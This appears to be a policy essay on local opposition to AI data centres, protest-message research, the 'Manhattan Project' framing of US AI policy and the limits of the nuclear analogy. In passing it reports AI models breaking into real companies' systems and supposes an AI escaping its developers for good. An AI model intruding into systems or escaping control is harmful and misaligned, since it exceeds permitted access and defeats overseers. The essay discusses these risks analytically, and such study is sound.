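In a March 2026 poll, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). Of all respondents, 48% were strongly opposed and only 7% were strongly in favour.

Gallup modelled its data centre question on one about nuclear power plants that it has asked since 2001. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has never exceeded 63%. A larger share of Americans therefore oppose a local data centre than have opposed a local nuclear plant in any survey in the series. But the series began too late to measure opposition just after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

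In April Gallup asked a separate sample why they supported or opposed the centres. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share about higher bills and other costs. Most of the rest had concerns about AI itself. Two-thirds of supporters gave economic reasons, mainly jobs.

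Water is only one of many complaints, and concern for the environment explains only part of the opposition. Among people who said they worried about the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, but so did 52% of those who said they did not. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents were opposed, although Democrats (56%) were more likely than Republicans (39%) to be strongly opposed.

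Gallup asked people about data centres in their own area, so the poll cannot show how many want fewer overall. Someone might oppose a data centre nearby but be happy to use the services of one elsewhere. Gallup describes this attitude as "not in my backyard".

*Waging Nonviolence* reports that more than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined a coalition to stop data centres. In 2026 the New York State Assembly passed a bill that could become the first statewide moratorium, though a bill also needs approval from the state senate and the governor. Seattle became the largest American city to adopt a moratorium, after residents sent its council more than 96,000 emails.

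Data centres have also become an election issue. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, residents received flyers promising investment and well-paid jobs if they approved Project Jupiter, a very large planned data centre. Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate endorsed by Senator Bernie Sanders, ran for local office opposing the project and won the primary in June 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong. Voters may have had other reasons for choosing her, and one primary is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

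Opponents won one of their clearest victories earlier, in the Netherlands. In 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre on 410 acres of farmland outside Zeewolde, a town of just over 22,000 people. It would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Officials had negotiated for two years without telling residents which company was involved. The council approved the project that December, but within months the government imposed a moratorium on very large data centres and a party opposed to data centres won a majority on the council. The Dutch senate then blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and Meta gave up in July 2022.

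### Which harms move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a trial in March 2026 to find out which of AI's harms would move people to act. The researchers tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered harms including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. Participants were most willing to act on environmental damage and least willing to act on extinction.

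*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds that the trial was randomised and preregistered, and gives some of the scores on an index of willingness to act.

| Subject of the argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Extinction | 14 |

These scores look more precise than they are. The index presumably sets the most effective argument at 100, in which case a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act, or even that a seventh as many would act as for the top argument. Some of the smaller gaps may also be due to chance. If each participant read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and at that rate, a difference of less than seven percentage points between two groups of this size could easily be chance.

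The petition makes the trial more convincing than a survey of intentions, although signing one takes little effort. In the lab's Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the researchers had warned that messages might work in an experiment and fail in a real campaign. They had planned a study in Britain and the United States with about 1,600 people in eight groups. The trial they ran had more participants and tested more arguments, but its British results may not hold for Americans arguing over a site in their own county.

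The lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. The researchers could assign arguments at random but not feelings, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier. The Climate Emergency Fund, which funds the lab, has a stake in the subject and in 2026 directed over a third of its grants to campaigns about data centres and AI. The lab registered its plans in advance, which limits how much this interest could affect the analysis, but the result still depends on how well the lab wrote each argument.

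In an earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about extinction but a different one about what works best. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them.

| | Social Change Lab | Trippenbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,467 | 1,063 |
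| Most effective subject | Environmental harm | Jobs and children |
| Least effective subject | Extinction | Extinction |

The LessWrong post suggests, as a partial explanation, that the lab did not test harm to children from AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The result for job loss is harder to explain. It is the harm that people mention most often without prompting, but in the lab's trial it moved them much less than environmental damage did. People may worry about losing their jobs to AI but see nothing they can do about it, whereas a council can refuse a data centre a permit.

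Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own death and become defensive when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic. They also engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives. These are established findings in psychology, but the paper applies them to extinction messages mostly by argument. Other explanations are possible, such as that many people in 2025 may simply have thought extinction from AI was unlikely.

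Opinion on losing control of AI could change quickly, and the polls already conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern as steady at around 60%, while the LessWrong post says it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The post cites the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's four authors work. Differently worded questions may explain the gap. The lab's trial took place months before Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems, and a British audience might react differently now.

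The LessWrong post also compares protests. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest demonstration, held in London in February 2026. At about the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and ended plans for a data centre. But marching takes much more effort than signing. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training drew more than 30,000 signatures, and no laboratory paused. The Pennsylvania petition probably succeeded because it asked a local body for something that body could grant.

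None of this shows which danger is greatest. If extinction is hard to campaign on, campaigners have a reason to talk about something else first. The entrepreneur who wrote the LessWrong post draws that conclusion while insisting that the risk is serious. The trial also does not test the distraction hypothesis, because someone who acts out of concern about water might also come to care about catastrophe.

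### The parallel with the fallout campaign

The trial fits I. F. Stone's view that parents acted against nuclear testing because of what was in their babies' milk. The campaigns against nuclear testing and data centres both turned a remote technology into a household matter, and both had to force out information that others preferred to keep quiet. The St. Louis tooth survey gave parents figures independent of the Atomic Energy Commission, and campaigners in Uruguay had to go to court to find out how much water Google wanted.

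In 1959, Americans considered nuclear war the country's most urgent problem, and groups such as SANE campaigned against both the tests and the arms race. By contrast, people in the five countries that the Seismic Foundation surveyed in June 2025 ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Most people fighting a data centre are therefore mainly opposing the data centre itself, rather than using it to draw attention to an AI catastrophe that they already fear.

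Trippenbach and colleagues consider the objection that the film *The Day After* moved the public in 1983 with a story about nuclear war. They reply that people could imagine such a war because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Those memories probably helped, but they can't explain why concern rose and fell, because they were fresher in 1965, when far fewer Americans worried about nuclear war than in the early 1980s. Worsening relations with the Soviet Union fit the dates better. By the same reasoning, people might become much more worried about an AI catastrophe if events made one seem likely, even though nobody has lived through anything like it.

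Fallout also spread so widely that moving a test to another county would not have protected anyone. Parents in Missouri and New York had the same interest in stopping it, and a few governments could end it with one agreement. But when a town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it in the next town. The campaign therefore has to win hundreds of separate decisions, or persuade a state or national government to make one for everybody.

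### Protests against nuclear power plants

Protests against nuclear power plants look more like the data centre campaigns, because both opposed particular buildings that needed local land and official permission. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, which was never built. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied a site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The owners abandoned one of Seabrook's two planned reactors, and the other opened in 1990, years late and after its main owner had gone bankrupt.

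American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, only partly because of protests. Orders had already fallen steeply before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and building costs and interest rates were rising. Protests and lawsuits added years of delay, which made reactors an even worse investment. Data centres are much quicker to build, and the companies behind them are richer than the utilities were, so the same tactics may hurt them less. Opponents would probably do more damage if demand for AI weakened or borrowing became expensive.

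The protests also show why neighbours can be unreliable allies for people who fear a larger danger. A reactor accident most threatens the people who live nearby, so they had a special reason to care about the worst case as well as the everyday nuisance. People who live beside a data centre hear its fans and may pay higher bills, but they are no more exposed to an AI catastrophe than anyone else. A company can satisfy them by installing quieter fans and setting up a fund for their bills, without changing the models it runs.

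Blocking nuclear power plants did little or nothing to limit nuclear weapons, because the US government made its weapons plutonium in its own reactors, at Hanford and at Savannah River in South Carolina. Fossil fuels supplied much of the electricity that the cancelled plants would have generated, and pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Opponents of data centres could similarly do harm if they pushed construction from a place with clean power and plentiful water to one with neither.

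The protests did help build a movement. Mobilization for Survival, an American coalition founded in 1977, opposed both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and it brought experienced organisers into the disarmament campaigns that followed. Climate and AI safety groups hope that the data centre fights will do the same for them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that an organised public could defend rules on testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which would help with both present and catastrophic dangers. It concedes that this overlap is the least proven part of its case.

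### Whether fewer data centres would mean less compute

The Partial Test Ban Treaty removed most fallout but did not limit how many warheads countries could build. Stopping data centres could achieve more, because their computers train and run AI models. A campaigner who cares only about water might still slow the development of dangerous AI, just as cutting off Hanford's water would have stopped its plutonium production.

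In *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, campaign strategist Chris Rose (2026) proposes that governments halt data centre construction, to make a pause in AI development real and give themselves time to write rules. Rose was writing in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other AI leaders had called for a slowdown, and distrusts the voluntary measures that Amodei proposed. A building site is easier to inspect than a promise about software, but a halt to construction would leave every existing data centre running, and companies could go on training more capable models in them.

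According to the LessWrong post, community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. It is hard to tell how much compute this represents, because companies may finish a delayed project later or build it somewhere else, and an announced cost can cover many years of spending. Project Jupiter alone is priced at $165 billion, more than the total stalled in 2025.

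An invented example shows how much a shortfall might matter. Suppose that the world's compute doubles every 12 months, and that opposition keeps the total at a fixed fraction *f* below what it would otherwise have been. Any given level of compute then arrives late by

delay = 12 months × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))

| Shortfall in compute (*f*) | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | just under 2 months |
| 25% | 5 months |
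| 50% | 12 months |

Even if the movement achieved far more than it ever has, it would delay the growth of compute by only about a year, assuming compute kept doubling at the same rate. A strict limit on total compute would do more, because the gap between the limit and what companies would otherwise have built would widen every year. Local refusals would not create such a limit unless nearly every community refused.

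The delay for the most capable models could also be shorter than the table suggests. A company short of compute could keep its largest training runs going and raise prices or cut services for ordinary customers. Researchers also find ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing, so a fixed number of machines can do more over time.

Nuclear testing moved underground in 1963, and data centre developers have several comparable ways to avoid local opposition. They can build where residents have less power to object. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that takes decisions about data centres away from towns and counties, and Ireland uses legislation to route large applications past local councils. Even the Dutch restrictions allow centres of more than 70 megawatts at two designated sites. Because the industry is worldwide, developers can also build in countries where protest is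 dangerous.

A company can also stay where it is and remove the cause of the complaint. In Uruguay, Google's project went ahead after the company agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water, which helped people who needed the water. This is the closest match to underground nuclear testing, because it ended most of the local harm but kept most of the activity that caused it. If opponents care mainly about water, better cooling could end their opposition while the amount of compute keeps growing.

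How long a restriction lasts depends partly on who imposed it. Engineers at Ireland's grid operator imposed the pause on new connections around Dublin, which lapsed in December 2025. *Waging Nonviolence* contrasts this with the Netherlands, where campaigners had won over parliament and the limits became national rules. But the Dutch rules restrict large buildings, not compute, so a company could spread its machines among smaller buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would cap the compute used for training.

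In one respect, data centres are harder to move than nuclear tests were. Weapons designers could learn most of what they needed from underground tests on land their own government controlled. An AI company leaving the United States must find enough power, get permission to export its chips, and place its most valuable machines under another government's jurisdiction. Nationwide opposition might therefore slow American AI companies considerably. It would also give them and their supporters in Washington a strong reason to override local objections in the name of national security.

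## The "Manhattan Project" framing in US AI policy, 2024–2026

In July 2026, as local opposition to data centres grew, the Trump administration was offering companies large areas of federal land to build them on. According to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), officials wanted to speed up AI development and overcome that opposition. They argued that the United States had to beat China and repeatedly compared the effort with the Manhattan Project. This is race framing, which presents a technology chiefly as something to build before a rival does. It uses nuclear history to put the risk of losing to a rival ahead of both AI's proximate harms and its possible catastrophes.

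### A recommendation to Congress

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, listed 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

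The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give a "DX" rating to the things AI developers need. Under the system the government uses to direct industrial production, suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. General Groves obtained a similar rating for the Manhattan Project in 1942. The recommendation includes no measure for keeping an AGI under control.

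In *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* (2024), a freelance journalist called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". The commission's introduction lists AI, computer chips, aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries that China wants to dominate. That is a good reason to expect competition, but a country can want a leading AI industry without running a crash programme to build AGI. The difference matters because the Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany and continued after the German effort had stopped.

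The commission can only advise, so its recommendation did not by itself provide any money or change any rules.

### Wright's "Manhattan Project 2"

On 28 February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, near the plants that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He told reporters, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," and said the United States had to win this race as it had won the first (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). That day, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried out AI models on research problems. OpenAI helped organise the event, and its co-founder Greg Brockman stood beside Wright at the news conference, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*.

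Wright was mainly asking for more energy. In a Department of Energy statement issued the same day, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he promised that the country would win but said that "first, we must unleash our energy dominance". WUOT's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025) reports that Wright, who used to run a fracking company, also said there was no climate crisis and that Americans should not be afraid of using energy to win the "AI arms race".

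Wright did not accept that the environmental harm was serious, so he gave up little by ranking it below a rival's lead. Someone who believed in the race but worried about the climate would face a much harder choice about how to power AI.

### Permits, land and money

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that serve them.

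American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. Trump directed agencies to create new exclusions from this requirement for work on these projects that normally has no significant effect. If federal aid such as loans and grants covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are also to presume that the government lacks substantial control over it, so the aid alone does not require a study. The order also directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits by changing rules under the clean air and clean water laws, and the Commerce Department to offer financial support.

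The same month, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Wright called this "a bold step to accelerate the next Manhattan Project".

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to build a shared AI platform for scientific research. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The platform would combine government supercomputers and scientific data so that AI systems could test hypotheses and run experiments. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had 270 days to demonstrate it on at least one problem. *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*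 (2025) states the goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

The Genesis Mission differs a lot from the commission's proposal. It applies AI to at least 20 scientific problems, whereas the proposal and the Manhattan Project each had a single goal. The order provides no money itself and depends on funding from Congress. It has detailed rules on cybersecurity and on vetting researchers, but none on losing control of AI systems.

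| Date | Step | Manhattan Project comparison | Money | Permits and environmental review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Commission's recommendation | Yes | Asked Congress for funding over several years | No change |
| February 2025 | Wright's remarks at Oak Ridge | Yes | None | No change |
| July 2025 | Order on data centre permits | No | Loans, grants and tax incentives | Faster permits and new exclusions from review |
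| July 2025 | Choice of four federal sites | Yes | Sought private investment | Relied partly on the permitting order |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Yes | Only what Congress provides | No change |

The one document that relaxed environmental review does not mention the Manhattan Project. Its stated aims are to extend America's lead in important technologies and protect national security. The belief that the country is in a race therefore seems to have mattered more than the nuclear comparison, although officials used the comparison to promote projects that would benefit from the new rules.

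### Data centres on old nuclear sites

In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease under the land programme at Savannah River, a former plutonium site (NNSA, 2026). Amentum would build a one-gigawatt data centre, which could draw more than three times as much power as wartime Oak Ridge. It would also build about two gigawatts of generating capacity, fuelled at first by gas and later nuclear. NNSA had not yet awarded a final lease, and the project still needed permits.

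Nine days later the Energy Department picked the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion data centre complex at Paducah, with its own gas power plant. In March it had announced a similar project at another old enrichment plant, in Ohio. Workers are still cleaning up both sites after decades of uranium processing, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

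Oak Ridge itself has done less well. The department promoted two sites there in October 2025, but by August 2026 it was no longer accepting the proposals it had requested and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*.

Building data centres on contaminated industrial land spares farmland like the land Meta wanted at Zeewolde, and a data centre with its own power plant need not raise its neighbours' bills. But new gas plants will add to air pollution and carbon emissions. Federal ownership also gives the people nearby less say, which is partly why officials like it.

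### The case for racing

The concern behind the framing is that an AI system that could break into foreign computer networks or speed up weapons research might give its first owner a large military advantage. The commission says China's leadership uses technology to modernise its forces and suppress dissent, and thinks hardly anyone could now dissuade Xi Jinping from actions that risked a catastrophic war. If the commission is right, a Chinese lead in AI could itself be a catastrophic risk. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the US military.

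A lead could also help with safety, because a country that is well ahead has time to stop and test its systems. Toby Ord's evidence that atomic secrets leaked quickly suggests that such a lead might be short. A race can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time even if the rival turns out to be far behind, as Germany did.

Made-up numbers show what the decision depends on. Suppose that racing would cut the chance of a rival getting there first from 50% to 20%, but would add two percentage points to the chance of people losing control of AI. Racing then reduces the expected harm if

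0.30 × harm from a rival's lead > 0.02 × harm from losing control

which is true if a rival's lead would be more than one-fifteenth as bad as losing control. Now suppose that the rival speeds up in response, so that racing cuts its chance only to 45%. A rival's lead would then have to be more than two-fifths as bad. People who think losing control would mean extinction will find this very hard to accept, since a Chinese lead would have to be nearly half as bad as the death of everyone.

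Much of the disagreement is therefore about how rivals react. In an interview for Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Mallory Stewart, assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden, worries that an arms race and a retreat from regulation will make all of AI's problems worse. The piece also quotes an Energy Department post: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." Common Dreams calls it an illusion that safety lies in outpacing rivals. That is too sweeping, because letting Nazi Germany build the only atomic bomb would have been dangerous. But the argument for racing needs evidence that the rival is racing too and would not slow down if the United States did.

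People who accept that there is an AI race can still disagree about what it requires. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons are to attract talent and fund research steadily, and that China, not the US, is applying them. Refugees such as Szilard, Fermi and Teller were central to the American project, so the history supports welcoming foreign scientists at least as much as it supports relaxing environmental rules.

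### Gibbons on who decides

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks writers have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who is in command, how safety works and the Manhattan Project label itself. In her view, examining these closely shows that the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas framing AI as a race implies that the country has no time to spare.

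Gibbons finds the analogy partly useful for thinking about who has the authority to act. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. The comparison raises the question of whether one executive should decide on a release. However, a launch would kill people within half an hour, while any harm from a released model would come later, through the people who misuse it.

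Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the nuclear analogy, in which two writers argue that nothing in the history of nuclear weapons resembles releasing a powerful general-purpose technology to the public. This is a serious problem for the Manhattan Project label, because the project made a weapon for one government, which tried to keep it secret. AI companies sell their models to customers around the world, so an American company could win the AI race and still supply criminals and, directly or indirectly, America's rivals.

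The "Manhattan Project" label also makes the original project's safety record look better than it was. The Army wanted to move quickly and keep the Trinity test secret, so it did not warn people nearby about fallout. A government that believes it is in a similar race will feel similar pressure to put speed and secrecy before safety.

### Tooze on who pays

The historian Adam Tooze criticized the comparison in an October 2026 Financial Times column, which *Al Bayan* published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, or "AI is not the new Manhattan Project". He thinks the White House uses the comparison to convey urgency and gravity, but also to reassure people, because the original project had brilliant scientists and ended in victory over fascism.

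Tooze objects that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that danger on the scale now discussed for AI appeared only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. This is right about the weapons that existed. But people on the project were already thinking about much larger dangers than the first bombs posed. They studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Bohr warned of an arms race.

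Tooze's main objection is about money and control. The Manhattan Project was a government programme, and it began an era of large public spending on university research, which Tooze says the Trump administration strongly opposes. AI grew out of search engines and online advertising. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and now increasingly rely on Wall Street. The Paducah project fits this description well, because the government is relying on an investment firm to raise its $100 billion, roughly three times what the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

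Private ownership changes how a race affects safety. Groves could order a delay without worrying about shareholders, though he rarely wanted one. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres needs to sell its next model on time. But government programmes also create financial interests. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and Tooze says that contractors worked hard to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would continue. The commission's plan to pay AI companies to race could give them the same incentive.

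### Slowing down in 2026

Some people who favour restraint have looked to arms control instead of the Manhattan Project. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws three warnings for AI from the history of arms control, beginning with the talks on a complete test ban that stalled over inspections in early 1963. Any agreement to slow AI would raise the same problem of showing that a rival is not secretly breaking it.

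The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) starts with that kind of practical problem. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The test ban is a useful parallel, whether or not the signatories had it in mind. The experts' work on detection in 1958 did not guarantee a complete ban, but it helped show the diplomats which partial ban they could verify.

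In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the proposal, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

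The obvious objection is that China would not wait. If the time horizons of a rival's models kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR measured, the rival would gain between a half and four-fifths of a doubling during each wait. A country with a one-year lead would lose only a modest part of it, but a country with a two-month lead might lose first place. Anyone who opposes the wait because of the race therefore needs to say how large the American lead is.

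Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own companies. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a small competitor. But AI companies would also profit from the subsidies and quick permits a race would bring, so their interests are a reason to scrutinize the arguments for racing as well as those for slowing down.

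In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposal is far less ambitious than the Baruch Plan of 1946. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

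LaRoche and Panda (2026), two specialists in nuclear policy, recommend the opposite order in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The events of 1946 mostly support them, and suggest that a government that waits for its rivals to agree may end up with no rules. The domestic campaign did draw scientists' attention away from the Baruch Plan, but Congress passed an atomic energy law that summer, while the plan was never adopted.

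## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

People have used nuclear history to argue for prioritizing extinction risk, for prioritizing present harms, and for beating China. Each argument depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons in the ways that matter. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists ten similarities and ten differences between the two.

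The equal score doesn't determine which dangers to address first. Both technologies can give a great power an edge over its rivals, for instance, but nobody could decide from this whether to deal with fallout or war first. Klyman and Piliero think the differences matter more, and they mainly ask whether controls designed for nuclear weapons would work on AI. The features below seem most relevant to ranking the dangers.

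| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Effects of blast, heat and radiation well known; effect on climate less certain | No agreed account of how it would happen |
| Cause | A decision to attack, perhaps a mistaken one | Misuse, or an accident in which people lose control |
| Demonstration | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None |
| Builders | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Civilian uses | A few, mainly electricity and medicine | Very many |
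| Copying | Every weapon needs its own uranium or plutonium | Anyone who has a model's files can copy it cheaply |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, chiefly for training |

### How well anyone understands the worst case

In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they considered the catastrophic effects of using nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, but those of AI uncertain and still changing.

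*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes more exactly between uncertainty that further measurement can resolve and uncertainty that it mostly cannot. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, so further measurements settled the question. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, further measurements will not help much, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

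Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research might show that it was zero all along. They count catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, as speculative, but they do not count nuclear war as speculative.

But a speculative risk need not be examined last. Atmospheric ignition was speculative in this sense in 1942, and physicists examined it early partly because calculation could largely settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to fund more research on AI's risks, but they object to costly restrictions based on a danger that may not exist.

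People also understood nuclear war less well in 1963, when the test ban was signed, than they do now. The nuclear winter study appeared in 1983, and the famine caused by a nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions. Anyone who considered only the effects known in 1963 would have underestimated the danger. A poor understanding of AI's worst case is therefore a reason to hesitate over expensive restrictions, but a weak reason to postpone studying that worst case.

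### Accident or intent

A nuclear war starts when someone launches a weapon. Misuse of AI also requires a decision, but loss of control would be an accident. The threat of retaliation can't prevent such an accident, because it only deters an enemy who is deciding whether to attack.

Rivals have a common interest in avoiding accidents. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero hope that the United States and China will share similar safety technology for AI. That may be difficult. One of the studies Hatz reviewed found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

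Accidents may also link AI's near and distant harms more closely than those of nuclear weapons were linked. Fallout came mostly from tests that went ahead as planned, whereas a war would have come from a decision in a crisis, so ending the tests did little to prevent a war. With AI, the same flaw in training or containment might let one system break into a stranger's computer during a test and another escape its developers for good. If so, work on preventing the smaller accident could help prevent the larger one. That gives even someone who cares only about catastrophe a good reason to take some of AI's present harms seriously, though the reason doesn't apply to water use or noise.

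Nuclear dangers are harder to divide into accidents and deliberate acts than they first appear. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists meeting, Ankit Panda blames misperception, poor communication and bad incentives for the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban missile crisis. Participants also worried that AI could speed up military decisions and remove delays that give leaders time to calm a crisis. An AI failure could then help start a nuclear war, which would make it pointless to rank the two technologies' catastrophes separately.

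### No Hiroshima so far

The United States needed more than 300 bombers to burn Tokyo and kill over 100,000 people in March 1945, but only one aircraft with one bomb to destroy Hiroshima that August. The change was obvious even to people who knew no physics. Panda thinks AI may never have such a clear turning point and may spread gradually, as electricity did.

Without a demonstration, people will tend to notice AI's present harms more than a possible catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is the greater danger. Governments therefore have a reason to study the possible catastrophe without waiting for voters to ask them to. But a demonstration is also evidence, and people who doubt that AI could kill billions can fairly point out that it has never done anything of the kind.

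Hiroshima changed policy less than this contrast suggests, since American officials had lost hope in international control within a year. People can also fail to recognise a breakthrough. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test, but analysts disagreed about whether it came from a weapon. Well afterwards, according to Panda, President Truman apparently still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A dangerous advance in AI could be harder to detect, because training a model doesn't release debris that aircraft can collect.

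### Companies and their customers

The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion in today's money and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. Most of the AI money is private. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero.

Private ownership matters when ranking the dangers of AI because companies respond to customers, investors and courts. Participants in the Washington meeting suggested that the US government rely on existing company law and tort law, under which injured people can sue. The law already gives companies some reason to reduce present harms, since an artist whose work a company has taken may be able to sue. It gives them much less reason to prevent a catastrophe such as extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, and this strengthens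 the case for public spending on preventing catastrophe.

The courts are little help with some present harms too, so we can't rely on lawsuits to address everything short of extinction. Nobody could prove that fallout from Trinity had caused a particular person's cancer, and someone who lost a job offer because of a biased model may never find out why.

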